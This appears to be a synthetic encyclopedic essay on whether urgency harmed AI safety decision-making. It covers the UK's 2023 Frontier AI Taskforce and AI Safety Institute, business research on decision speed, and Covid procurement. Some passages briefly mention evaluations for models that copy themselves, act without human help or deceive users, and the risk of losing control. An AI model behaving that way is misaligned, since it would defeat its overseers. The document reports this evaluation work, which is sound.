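# Fast AI safety actions later credited as successes

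## The charge against urgency and the cases held against it

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, campaigners, officials and funders who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction, and who work to prevent it. Much of it grew out of effective altruism (EA), which tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and the community around the website LessWrong. Many people in the movement expect machines to match or exceed human abilities within years. That expectation brings urgency, the belief or feeling that little time remains to act.

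Some critics, several of them inside the movement, think that feeling short of time led people in AI safety to decide badly and make major mistakes. The counter-cases to this "urgency critique" are actions that people took fast, under the same pressure, and that observers later judged successes.

The main cases against this charge are British and date from 2023. The UK government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce to study the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time), and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 1 and 2 November, the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies met to discuss those risks. That month it turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Defenders of urgency can also cite several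 quick policy campaigns in the United States.

### Two versions of the critique

The first argument against urgency is that people who believe they are in an emergency drop whatever looks slow, including careful thinking. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, reported that people had told her they were putting parts of their normal functioning on hold because of AI.

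Urgency also reduces consultation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers with shrinking timelines lose patience with writing papers at all. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the publication how someone who expects human-level AI in two years might think: "We can't be standing around writing." A group that skips outside review loses the people most likely to notice its errors. Urgency only partly explains why researchers skip review, however. Transformer adds that machine learning researchers have largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, because journals are slow and rivals may publish first.

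Urgency can also lead people to accept bad bargains, because a negotiator who doubts that there will be a next year has much less reason to refuse a poor offer and wait for a better one. In the LessWrong discussion *President Biden issues executive order on safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), one participant recalled how pleased people in the community had been in 2015 that Elon Musk was paying attention to AI risk. Musk went on to help found OpenAI, which many of the same people came to regard as a disaster. The participant also named FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that people were proud of until it turned out to be a fraud. Both episodes show people celebrating too early, but as told there, neither shows that a lack of time was the reason. A critic who uses them against urgency still has to show that it was.

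Another objection is that there is no single approaching event to set a deadline. *Cutting AI safety down to size*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls inflated urgency "a recipe for burnout" and argues that harms arrive at different speeds and only some can be undone, so the time to act is whenever intervention is possible. This is a good argument against counting down to one date but a weaker one against moving fast, because the chance to intervene may be short. Political scientists call such a chance a policy window, a brief period when political attention allows a measure that was not possible before and may not be afterwards.

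These considerations can support the claim that people always decide worse under urgency than they otherwise would have, or the different claim that urgency raises the risk of serious error. A single sound counter-case refutes the first claim but not the second, just as one safe journey by a drunk driver does not show that drunk driving is harmless.

Suppose that 10 in every 100 unhurried decisions end in serious error, and 30 in every 100 urgent ones. Urgency then triples the risk, but a defender could still compile an accurate list of the 70 urgent decisions that avoided serious error. To refute the claim about risk, the defender would have to show that urgent decisions go wrong no more often than comparable unhurried ones. A defender may also concede the higher risk and argue that it was worth taking, since a decision made too late may achieve nothing. The defender is then disputing only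 the advice that people draw from the critique.

A narrower historical claim is that a particular mistake happened because people felt short of time. Anyone making this claim needs evidence about that mistake. A success elsewhere does little to confirm or refute the claim, since urgency may have caused a mistake in one year and a useful institution in another.

### Sleepwalk bias and the surprise of 2023

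The arguments for a defence come mostly from people who were debating a different question, whether governments would respond to AI risk at all. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) used the term "sleepwalk bias" for the common forecasting error of underrating how strongly people will act to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Forecasters find it easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it, and they confuse predicting a disaster with warning of one. Schubert offered this as one consideration among several rather than a law. Comments on the essay give counter-examples, including the First World War, which diplomats failed to prevent even though the crisis built up for more than a month.

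Sammy Martin independently reached a similar idea during the pandemic. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), he reviewed forecasts that he and others had made that February and March and found that many had been too gloomy about the response. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown to the degree needed, but compliance was higher than expected. European lockdowns reduced the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, to between 0.6 and 0.8, and an epidemic shrinks when that number is below 1. Martin concluded that governments and individuals have a stronger short-term aversion to danger than many had supposed, though it fades once the threat no longer looks imminent.

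He acknowledged that advance planning had been as poor as the pessimists expected, and that a far more contagious virus would have overwhelmed the same response. In his AI scenario, people mostly ignore warnings for a couple of years, then attitudes change suddenly, and restrictions arrive just before the crisis or just too late. One reader objected that staying at home in a pandemic protects the person who does it as well as everyone else, so self-interest explained much of the response. Risks with a different structure might not produce the same response.

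Three years later, Barnett (2023) took up the question for AI itself in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. Writing on the day the summit opened, he argued against what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the summit, a congressional hearing, a statement by leading AI scientists on the risk of extinction, and an open letter calling for a pause in building larger models. All of this had happened while AI was still relatively harmless and its economic effects were tiny.

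Martin replied that he agreed. He thought the new Institute's plans disproved the fear that policymakers would not care about "deceptive alignment", in which a model feigns good behaviour while it holds other aims. The Institute planned to develop tests for deception by AI models before anyone had produced empirical evidence of deceptive alignment. He argued that observers had seen governments do nothing and inferred that they were incapable, when officials had not yet grasped evidence that seemed obvious to specialists. He expected officials to act once they grasped it, though not necessarily well. He put the state of AI governance at about the 60th percentile of what he had expected, and at the 98th percentile of what some others had expected.

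Those two figures show how much the verdict depends on what the forecaster expected. The same events are a triumph to someone who expected nothing and a mildly pleasant surprise to Martin. A strong reaction is also not the same as a good decision. In his pandemic essay, Martin credits reflexive aversion to danger where planning was missing, and he treats any foresight that governments do manage as a further gain.

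Barnett's argument is even harder for a defender of urgency to use. Judging by the timing of the government response, he thought its main cause was recent advances in language models rather than any special push by effective altruists. He expected substantial regulation to come by default. He feared that governments would "hastily implement poorly thought-out regulations", and he wanted the movement to work on the quality of the rules instead of campaigning for regulation as such. His example was the American copyright act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying itself infringed no copyright. That example shows lawmakers misunderstanding a technology, which can happen at any pace. A reader who agreed that the movement had underrated governments added that its pessimism had probably led people to catastrophise and made them ineffective. So a person can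 accept both the good news of 2023 and the critique of urgency.

### The argument in five premises

No one appears to have stated the whole argument from counter-cases in print. Martin and Barnett supply the claim that governments did better than expected; the claims that speed helped and that critics ignore such cases come from neither of them. Joined together, the parts make this argument:

1. The actions were fast.
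2. Urgency drove them.
3. They succeeded.
4. Speed contributed to the success.
5. Critics leave such cases out when they judge what urgency does.

The conclusion is that the urgency critique rests on a biased sample.

An action was fast if it took less time from decision to result than governments usually take to found a similar body or convene a similar meeting.

Motive is harder to establish. Memos, speeches and job advertisements from the period are better evidence than later recollections, since people tidy up their reasons afterwards. The critique concerns people in AI safety, so a counter-case also needs to show that their belief that time was short influenced the decision, for instance because they advised the minister or staffed the unit and pressed for an earlier date. If ministers hurried because chatbots filled the news, the episode shows that a government can move quickly but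 little about how urgency affects the movement. Barnett leans towards this explanation of the ministers' haste in 2023.

The main risk in calling an action a success is judging too soon. In the executive-order discussion, which began on the day the White House announced the order, participants called it "way more than I expected" and perhaps the most sweeping government action on AI so far. The participant who recalled OpenAI and FTX was less impressed, noting that the main safety provisions mostly commissioned assessments and reports. Nearly two years later, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), part of If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, held that governments had "yet to muster anything approaching a serious response". The verdicts differ partly because the early enthusiasts compared events with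 what they had feared, while the later criticism is based on a view of what the danger requires. A fair test first sets a standard that covers what the action was supposed to achieve, whether it achieved that, whether the result lasted, and whether people with no stake in it agree.

Whether speed contributed depends on what would have happened had the same people acted later, more slowly or not at all. Slower efforts in other countries can help answer this, as can evidence that the policy window closed soon afterwards. Any checks that the organisers skipped and any harms that appeared later count against speed. Martin observed that the British government had modelled its response on its Covid vaccine taskforce, working around the usual bureaucracy and recruiting quickly, but he left open whether this "startup" approach was useful or just hype. If Barnett is right that regulation was coming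 anyway, speed may have done little more than bring it forward by months.

A fast action's success does not by itself disprove the claim that urgency always harms, because the action might have turned out better with another six months of preparation. To disprove that claim, a defender has to show both that the result was good and that hurrying did not make it worse in any way that mattered.

Critics of urgency, including the researcher Richard Ngo in his retrospective, have compiled lists of mistakes. Checking whether these lists omit counter-cases requires knowing what rule each critic used to choose cases, and whether successes achieved under urgency met that rule but were left out. Defenders face the same check, because a list compiled by looking for successes doesn't show how often urgent decisions fail. Some critics may not rely on a sample at all, and may argue instead from how people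 think under pressure or from what happens to research without outside review. Answering such an argument requires evidence that the mechanism it proposes is weak, or that people in AI safety found ways to guard against it.

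## Speed, urgency and haste told apart

Urgency is a state of mind, and it can be unwarranted. Speed is measured by the time from a decision to its result. Haste is speed gained by skipping checks, consultation or thought that the decision needed. People often treat the three as the same thing, which causes much of the dispute over the counter-cases.

Whether a check was "needed" under that definition is hard to judge, because after a failure every missing check looks necessary. A fair judgment depends on what people could have known at the time. Skipping a check was hasty if it had a reasonable chance of changing the decision and waiting for it would have done less harm than the mistakes it might have caught. This is true even if nothing went wrong, as when a surgeon forgets to ask about allergies and the patient has none.

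This definition makes haste bad almost automatically, so a critic proves little by showing that hasty decisions are poor. It is more useful to test whether urgency makes haste more likely.

### Four invented units

Suppose governments usually need a year to open a unit for testing AI models. One minister believes dangerous models are only months away and opens hers in four months. She hires twice the usual staff and runs the security vetting while builders are still fitting out the offices. Two outside reviewers get a week instead of a month to read the testing plan, and the unit rewrites the part they object to. She acted urgently and fast and kept the checks, though a strict judge might ask whether a week was long enough for the review.

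A minister in another country shares her belief and also opens his unit in four months, but he does so by waiving a ten-day security review of the company that will store the developers' models. The waiver is hasty when he grants it, whether or not anyone later steals a model.

In a third country, nobody feels hurried. A national laboratory already tests medical software, so it has vetted staff, secure computers and a standard contract with companies. When the cabinet asks for an AI unit, the laboratory opens one in four months as routine work.

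The prime minister of a fourth country declares AI an emergency, and two departments then argue for 20 months over which should lead the response. The plan goes back for revision whenever an alarming new model comes out. Everyone feels short of time, but the unit opens later than it would have in a calmer country.

Opening dates alone don't distinguish the three units, which all opened in four months. Only the waived security review supports the urgency critique. The laboratory's success isn't evidence against the critique, because urgency played no part in it. The quarrelling departments show that urgency does not guarantee speed. Haste can also occur without urgency, as when an official waives a review because he trusts an old supplier or finds the paperwork tedious.

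### Fast deciders in business

The best-known evidence that speed and care can go together comes from the microcomputer industry of the mid-1980s. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, traced ten major decisions at eight firms with 50 to 500 employees. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top management team and combined their accounts into a timeline. Four firms took six weeks to four months to reach their decisions, and the other four took six to eighteen months. Eisenhardt put the averages at 2.8 and 14 months.

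Eisenhardt concluded that fast executives used more information and weighed more options than slow ones, contrary to what earlier scholars had expected. The fast teams tracked orders, cash and stock daily or weekly, and held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week. They considered two to four options at once. The slow teams considered two each time, and in three of their five decisions they turned to the second only after the first had failed. The difference in the number of options is modest, and one of the fast decisions also involved only two.

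The fast teams were thorough only in some respects. They wanted current facts about the business and had little interest in long forecasts, whereas one slow team spent about six months predicting technical trends. The fast teams also compared several options briefly instead of studying one in depth. When a firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap lost its preferred alliance partner, it quickly made a deal with its second choice, and it had bank credit and a share offering in reserve. A slower firm spent nine months on a single product option and, when that fell through, took another five months to find a replacement.

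Slow firms could also make hasty decisions. At one, which Eisenhardt calls Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on a product plan for most of a year. His colleagues rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting, and he then chose a different product without consulting anyone. A group that delays too long can skip the same checks as a group that panics.

Eisenhardt also linked speed to commercial success, though she called this evidence "tenuous". Sales at the fast firms rose sharply over the following year, and one of the slow firms went bankrupt. Eight cases cannot separate the effect of speed from that of good management, which might produce both quick decisions and high sales. She also warned that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors.

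She measured how long executives took to decide, from the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting, to the firm's commitment. The speed of a counter-case is the time from decision to result, so applying her results to governments requires care. A cabinet can decide overnight and then take two years to deliver. Her work is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for in a fast government project: up-to-date facts, several options under consideration and experienced advisers.

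A larger British survey supports the distinction between speed and haste. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, asked managers at 117 firms about one recent strategic decision each. How fast a team decided had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how thoroughly it gathered and analysed information. More thorough teams tended to make better-rated decisions (a correlation of 0.35). One manager at each firm rated both speed and thoroughness from memory, so the figures reflect impressions.

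### When speed pays

*Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) provides the strongest general evidence in favour of speed. It used data gathered from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast strategic decisions predicted later growth and profit. Because the growth came afterwards, it is less likely that success had made the executives quick, although able management could still explain both the speed and the growth. Shepherd and colleagues describe the research as a field experiment with hypothetical choices, so it may be better evidence of how executives respond to an exercise than of how they run a firm.

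Other researchers found that the benefit of speed depends on circumstances. Judge and Miller linked speed to higher performance only in industries that change quickly. Shepherd and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Forbes, in which new firms that made strategic decisions fast were less likely to survive.

Shepherd and colleagues suspected that the conflict arose because earlier researchers had looked at how fast a firm's surroundings were changing but neglected how forgiving they were. A firm can correct a mistake in a forgiving market, where money and opportunities are plentiful, but a single mistake may put it out of business in a hostile one.

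The researchers approached 236 British firms, and half gave complete answers. At each firm, one senior manager described how quickly a decision was made and the state of the market, and another rated the quality of the decision. Using two managers made it less likely that one person's general enthusiasm would bias every answer. Nearly half the decisions concerned marketing, such as support for a new product, and the rest included mergers, new premises and reorganisations.

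Across all the firms, speed had no significant effect on quality. Faster decisions were clearly better in fast-changing, forgiving markets and worse in fast-changing, hostile ones. Chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the first less than once in a thousand times, and as the second about three times in a hundred. The combination of speed with both market features explained only about another 5 per cent of the variation in quality. The researchers surveyed each firm only once and acknowledged that following firms over time would give better evidence of cause.

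No government unit or campaign took part in this research, but the distinction between forgiving and hostile conditions applies well to both. A testing unit with a secure budget can revise a poor method next month, but a campaign for a bill that will get only one vote may have no chance to fix a bad draft, and the failure could discredit the idea for years. Acting fast therefore makes more sense for the unit than for the campaign, unless the campaign's policy window is about to close.

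The research is less helpful on how to decide both quickly and well. *Fast and high quality decision making*, a paper on how firms might do both, describes the existing theory as limited.

### Feeling the pressure

Executives who decide quickly may feel calm, so research on decision speed reveals little about urgency. Experiments on time pressure are more relevant because participants feel the deadline the experimenter sets. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) briefly reviews this work but is not a meta-analysis.

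In the experiments, people adapt to a deadline in several ways. Some work faster. Others filter information, ignoring what they consider unimportant. People also fall back on habit, and a few let the deadline pass. Many switch from weighing every option fully to a simpler rule, such as choosing the option that is best on the feature that matters most. The simpler rule can give better results when time is short, because knowing a little about several good options is more useful than knowing everything about one.

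In these experiments, time pressure reduced creativity, made people more likely to see only an object's usual use, and generally lowered the value of what they chose. But it sometimes helped. In an experiment by Svenson and Benson, people under pressure were less swayed by trivial changes in a problem's wording. Other researchers found that pressure made people less drawn to the compromise option and could end procrastination.

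The evidence on how pressure affects performance is more mixed than people in the AI safety debate tend to assume. In a comment under her essay on emergencies, Salamon wrote that, from what she had been told, researchers had found people more prone to most biases when rushed, and that con artists exploit this. The wording experiment is an exception, but pressure still tends to make performance worse overall.

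Maule and Summers warn that most participants were students making hypothetical choices, often between apartments or gambles. They knew of no research on whether the effects carried over to experienced managers, so they surveyed 220 people, mostly managers and directors, about a recent decision under time pressure. Some said the pressure had hindered them, and others said it was a challenge that improved the decision. The respondents were judging their own decisions, so their answers are weak evidence that those decisions were good.

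A laboratory deadline also lasts for only one task, while a belief that AI will transform the world within a few years can shape a whole career. A long study of a single company may be more instructive about that kind of urgency than a brief experiment. In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) observed an Internet start-up for 19 months and concluded that a firm's need for speed can result from its own earlier emphasis on speed. People normally attribute this need to competitors or customers. According to Shepherd and colleagues, the start-up's fast decisions led to still faster ones until it went bankrupt.

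One company's case cannot show how common the trap is, but it does show that promises made to win support are a place to look for it. A government unit that wins its budget by promising results in three months has created a deadline that AI did not impose. A campaign that tells donors this year is the last chance will find it awkward to ask them for patience the next. If such promises caused the hurry, the pace of AI does not justify it.

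### Preparation, and what to give up in an emergency

People can often act fast without haste because they did the slow work earlier, as Eisenhardt's fast teams did. Zap's finance chief ran a computer model of the business every week, and the model showed a coming cash shortage in time for the firm to arrange its alliance. At three of the four fast firms, the chief executive already knew his closest adviser from a previous job. When these teams faced a large decision, they already had figures to work from and knew whom to trust.

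The same applies to the invented laboratory that opened an AI unit in four months. That figure leaves out the years it had spent vetting staff and developing a standard contract. So a defender who credits a fast result to urgency should first account for the earlier preparation. Preparation can also turn out to be unsuitable. A laboratory that had vetted the wrong kind of specialist would have had to start again or skip the vetting.

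Salamon applied similar reasoning to people's lives in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* The first of her two principles for choosing a response is that the time-scale of the emergency matters. People can borrow from the future by missing sleep, running up debts or calling in favours. Staying up all night may be wise for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but not for someone with a year.

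Her other principle concerns how well people understand the problem. A homeowner who will lose the house unless they pay the mortgage knows what to do, and may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Someone without a reliable plan should protect their general abilities, because they can't yet tell which ones the problem will demand. Salamon listed trust, scientific knowledge, experience of working in groups and close friendships among the things worth building before advanced AI arrives.

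She thought the most dangerous period might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody had an accurate idea of how to make AI safe. Her advice against burning out rested more on this lack of knowledge than on the timescale. Evidence that AI is arriving sooner than she expected would therefore not be enough to overturn her advice, though a convincing plan for making AI safe would weaken it more.

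The sharpest objection in the comments came from a reader called Buck. He suggested, while stressing that he was unsure, that some people are good enough to be hired for AI safety work only if they work an obsessive 60 hours a week. He thought it might be right for them to try, even at the risk of burning out and leaving for good, particularly if many more people will want to do the work later and an hour now is worth more than an hour then.

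Salamon agreed that this could be correct if a single engineering project mattered and the work would last only a year or two, but she did not think AI safety was like that. New staff get better with experience, which offsets much of the advantage of working early, and confused fields need people alert enough to notice when a project no longer makes sense. In 2009 she had told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, after which others would make her contribution negligible, but thirteen years later she still considered it significant.

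Other readers doubted that ordinary life builds as much capacity as Salamon claimed. Ben Pace pointed out that people spend much of their time on things like watching videos and improving their local status. A reader, steven0461, asked why an hour of Egyptology would do more good than an hour of thinking about AI risk. Salamon had no worked-out answer and said some of her views were hard to justify. Rob Bensinger liked the essay but thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves.

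Her evidence that urgency had harmed people was also thin. When Howie Lempel asked how many people had told her they had lost serious hobbies or interests because of worry about AI, she could easily name five who had said so unprompted, and guessed that the same was true of about 20 more. Another reader wondered whether such people would have neglected themselves in any line of work.

The essay is about individuals, but its two principles fit organisations reasonably well. A team preparing for an event on a fixed date has a short time-scale and a fairly clear task, so a few months of long hours may be sensible, even if staff have less energy afterwards, but years of such hours would not be. Exhaustion is a separate problem from haste, since staff can carry out every check properly and still wear themselves out.

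### Vaccines and protective equipment in 2020

During the Covid pandemic, the British government made two very large sets of purchases very quickly, with different results. In April 2020 ministers set up the Vaccine Taskforce, which later served as a model for the AI Taskforce. It bought vaccines before anyone knew which would work, while other officials bought masks, gowns and gloves for health and care staff.

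The Vaccine Taskforce recruited specialists from industry and spread its money across several types of vaccine. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) that by December the taskforce had signed or provisionally agreed deals for up to 357 million doses of seven vaccines. Like Zap, it pursued several options so that one failure would not stop it. The government risked paying for doses it would never use, but it did not skip the safety trials. An independent regulator examined the trial data as they arrived and authorised the first vaccine on 2 December.

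The equipment buyers did get huge quantities of supplies, but at a high price. In *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the National Audit Office calculated that the government had spent £12.5 billion between February and July on items that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. A worldwide shortage accounts for most of the difference. The office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) raised more troubling questions about safeguards. Officials had created a priority lane for suppliers recommended by ministers, members of Parliament and others. About one in ten of those suppliers won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the rest. In some cases officials had not properly recorded why they chose a supplier or how they had dealt with conflicts of interest.

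Officials had good reason to buy masks without an ordinary competition between suppliers, which takes weeks, because hospitals needed the masks within days. Failing to write down the reasons for their choices was haste, since it saved almost no time and made favouritism and error harder to detect.

Preparation also differed. Researchers at Oxford had already used the technology behind their Covid vaccine in work on MERS, a related disease. The national stockpile of protective equipment was meant for an influenza pandemic and lacked gowns, which Covid wards needed.

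The equipment buyers had the harder task, however. They were competing with governments worldwide for goods that staff needed at once, while the Vaccine Taskforce had months before there was anything to deliver. Some of the difference in results would probably have remained even if both groups had kept the same safeguards.

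## How the UK built its AI Safety Institute in 2023

The British government announced the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence policy. On 24 April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised it an initial £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are trained on enormous amounts of data and can do many different tasks. Ministers expected the first trials in public services within six months.

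On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, gave much more prominence to safety research, which Hogarth was to push forward before the AI Safety Summit. On 7 September he published his first progress report, and the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the Institute in a speech on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, the last day of the summit.

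| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Days since funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Ministers promise £100 million | – | 0 |
| 18 June 2023 | Ministers appoint Hogarth | 55 | 55 |
| 7 September 2023 | Renaming and first progress report | 81 | 136 |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the Institute | 49 | 185 |
| 2 November 2023 | Sunak launches the Institute | 7 | 192 |
| 5 February 2024 | Hogarth reports that pre-deployment testing has begun | 95 | 287 |

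The Institute launched seven days after Sunak's speech, but it took over the Taskforce's researchers, chair and advisers. A fairer measure of its speed is the 137 days from Hogarth's appointment to the launch, or the 192 days from the funding. The March announcement came at least 24 days before the funding. The Institute had no chief executive at launch. Ministers promised to start looking for one shortly in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament.

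The institute's main job is testing models, so its launch was only a partial result. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that staff had begun testing leading companies' models before release. He didn't say when the tests began, so the government took at most 287 days to go from setting a budget to testing models before deployment.

### How the Taskforce moved quickly

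Hogarth reported to Sunak as well as to the technology secretary, and the government promised him the same "delegated authority" that the Vaccine Taskforce had been given. He had founded a music start-up and a venture capital fund but had never worked in the civil service, and he admitted in the Taskforce's first progress report that he was "still learning how to speak ‘civil service’" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Sunak made up for his inexperience by releasing one of his own senior aides, Ollie Ilott, to run the Taskforce as its director. Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, had worked on Brexit, and had a reputation for building good teams.

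The Taskforce had a dedicated budget before it had a chair, so Hogarth could start recruiting without first bidding for funds. The Treasury still applied its usual controls, and the department's most senior civil servant remained answerable for the spending. When the Taskforce became the Institute, ministers promised to match its 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

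Recruitment was harder. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the Taskforce, had about 1,500 civil servants in June but only one frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to advise Donelan and had three years' experience in the field. Hogarth decided to track progress by adding up the years of frontier research experience in his team:

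- June 2023: 3 years
- 7 September 2023: more than 50 years
- 30 October 2023: 150 years
- January 2024: 168 years

The total tripled in the seven weeks before the summit, then grew by only 12 per cent in the following three months. Hogarth said he had used the time after the summit to consolidate the team. His measure is also generous, because a professor who keeps a university post can add as many years to the total as someone who works at the Taskforce full-time. Yarin Gal, the first research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge joined to help plan research before the summit and later returned to academic work. A head-count is easier to interpret. Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave a figure of more than 30 that May.

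The 2023 progress reports mention no exemption from civil-service rules on pay or hiring. Hogarth's first report said new staff had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs after government. In the second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted it could not compete with AI companies on salaries and had to "compete on mission" instead. Hogarth also learned on a trip to California that researchers he had never asked for help were urging their friends to join. Pay remained a handicap. By 2026, staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article.

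The Taskforce moved quickly partly because it used tests and teams that other organisations had spent years building. Hogarth could not have hired and trained equivalent teams in 11 weeks. One partner, ARC Evals, had examined OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to see whether they could copy themselves and operate without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on how AI might assist hackers. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to shape technology, lent its two founders to develop tests of social effects. By 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, and by February the Institute had more than 20.

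The Taskforce first got computing power from the prime minister's data science team. It also supported plans for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that was to form part of a national research network. Ministers later promised the Institute priority access to that network. Isambard-AI did not yet exist in October 2023, so it could not have helped with the summit demonstrations.

### Fear of AI and hopes for growth

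Hogarth clearly felt that time was short. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a Financial Times essay, Hogarth (2023) recalled a London dinner that February. A leading researcher there told him that artificial general intelligence (AI able to generate new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can) was "possible from now onwards". At home he thought of his four-year-old, and his shock turned to anger that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth. He had also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

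Several companies were waiting for new chips, and he expected the models they trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times as much computing power as the largest existing ones. He therefore said governments had "a window through 2023" to take control by regulating access to advanced hardware.

Hogarth's essay cannot explain why the Taskforce existed, because ministers had already announced it when Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarised the essay on 14 April. They announced the £100 million at least ten days later. The essay may explain why they chose Hogarth, although they have not said so. They did give him the job soon after he told Financial Times readers that AI might destroy humanity.

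Hogarth had proposed that researchers should build the most dangerous systems only inside a sealed, secure facility, and that legislators should question AI executives under oath. Ministers did not adopt this programme. They gave him a unit to study and test models, with no power to stop a company from releasing one. He had also predicted that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake governments up, a mistake that Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. The British government committed £100 million within two weeks of that prediction and hired him two months later.

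Ministers also wanted to move quickly, but at first mainly for economic reasons. "We need to act now to seize the opportunities AI can offer," Donelan said in April. In the accompanying press release, the government cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple national productivity growth, and promised to help make Britain a "science and technology superpower by 2030". It also promised safe and reliable AI, largely because businesses and the public would not use systems they distrusted. The urgency came from a fear of falling behind, so the April decision is poor evidence against the urgency critique.

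By the summer, ministers were talking much more about danger. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that he surprised his visitors by turning from economic benefits to risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a statement that ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then persuaded each of them to let the Taskforce test new models before release. Three years later, Sunak recalled that they had told him even they were surprised by the pace of development.

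The New York Times article traces the Institute's origin to that meeting, although ministers had already announced and funded the Taskforce by then. The meeting could explain the change in the Taskforce's purpose, since the June announcement of Hogarth's appointment emphasized safety far more than the April announcement had.

Sunak's speech of 26 October combined safety concerns with economic ambitions. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that terrorists might use AI to spread destruction and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, people could lose control of it. He also said that losing control was not something to lose sleep over "right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he would not "rush to regulate", partly because he did not see how to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. He argued that leading the world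 in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

National prestige was also a motive. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* claimed that the launch would cement Britain's position as a world leader in AI safety, and included endorsements from five governments and the heads of most of the leading AI companies. The American government was setting up its own institute at the same time, and Sunak could call his the world's first only if it opened sooner. This gave him a reason to move quickly regardless of how dangerous AI was.

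The progress reports are the strongest evidence that fear of AI hurried the work itself. On 30 October Hogarth wrote that a few companies would probably finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, and that independent testers needed to examine them before and after release. The AI Safety Institute gave the same explanation a year later, in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*: "We've had to move fast because AI moves fast." Because this agrees with what Hogarth wrote at the time, it is less likely to be a convenient story.

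Yet the summit set the deadline for that autumn's work. In September Hogarth appealed for recruits by stressing that it was only eight weeks away, and his researchers were preparing ten-minute demonstrations for its first day. The government had chosen that date itself, much like the start-up that Perlow and colleagues observed. The pace of AI made some early action reasonable, but it did not require demonstrations by 1 November.

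### Whose achievement was it?

The Taskforce relied heavily on people and organisations from the AI safety movement. By September its researchers included people from DeepMind, Microsoft, and two American non-profits that try to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Both non-profits were also helping the Taskforce from outside. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, sat on its advisory board. In October Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, became a partner, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of advanced AI.

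The movement may also have helped to change the Taskforce's purpose. The statement that troubled Sunak in May came from the Center for AI Safety, and he quoted it again in October. Without it, he might have spent the meeting on economic opportunities. But the statement mattered because the heads of the companies building the technology had signed it, and a campaigner making the same claim alone might not have reached the prime minister.

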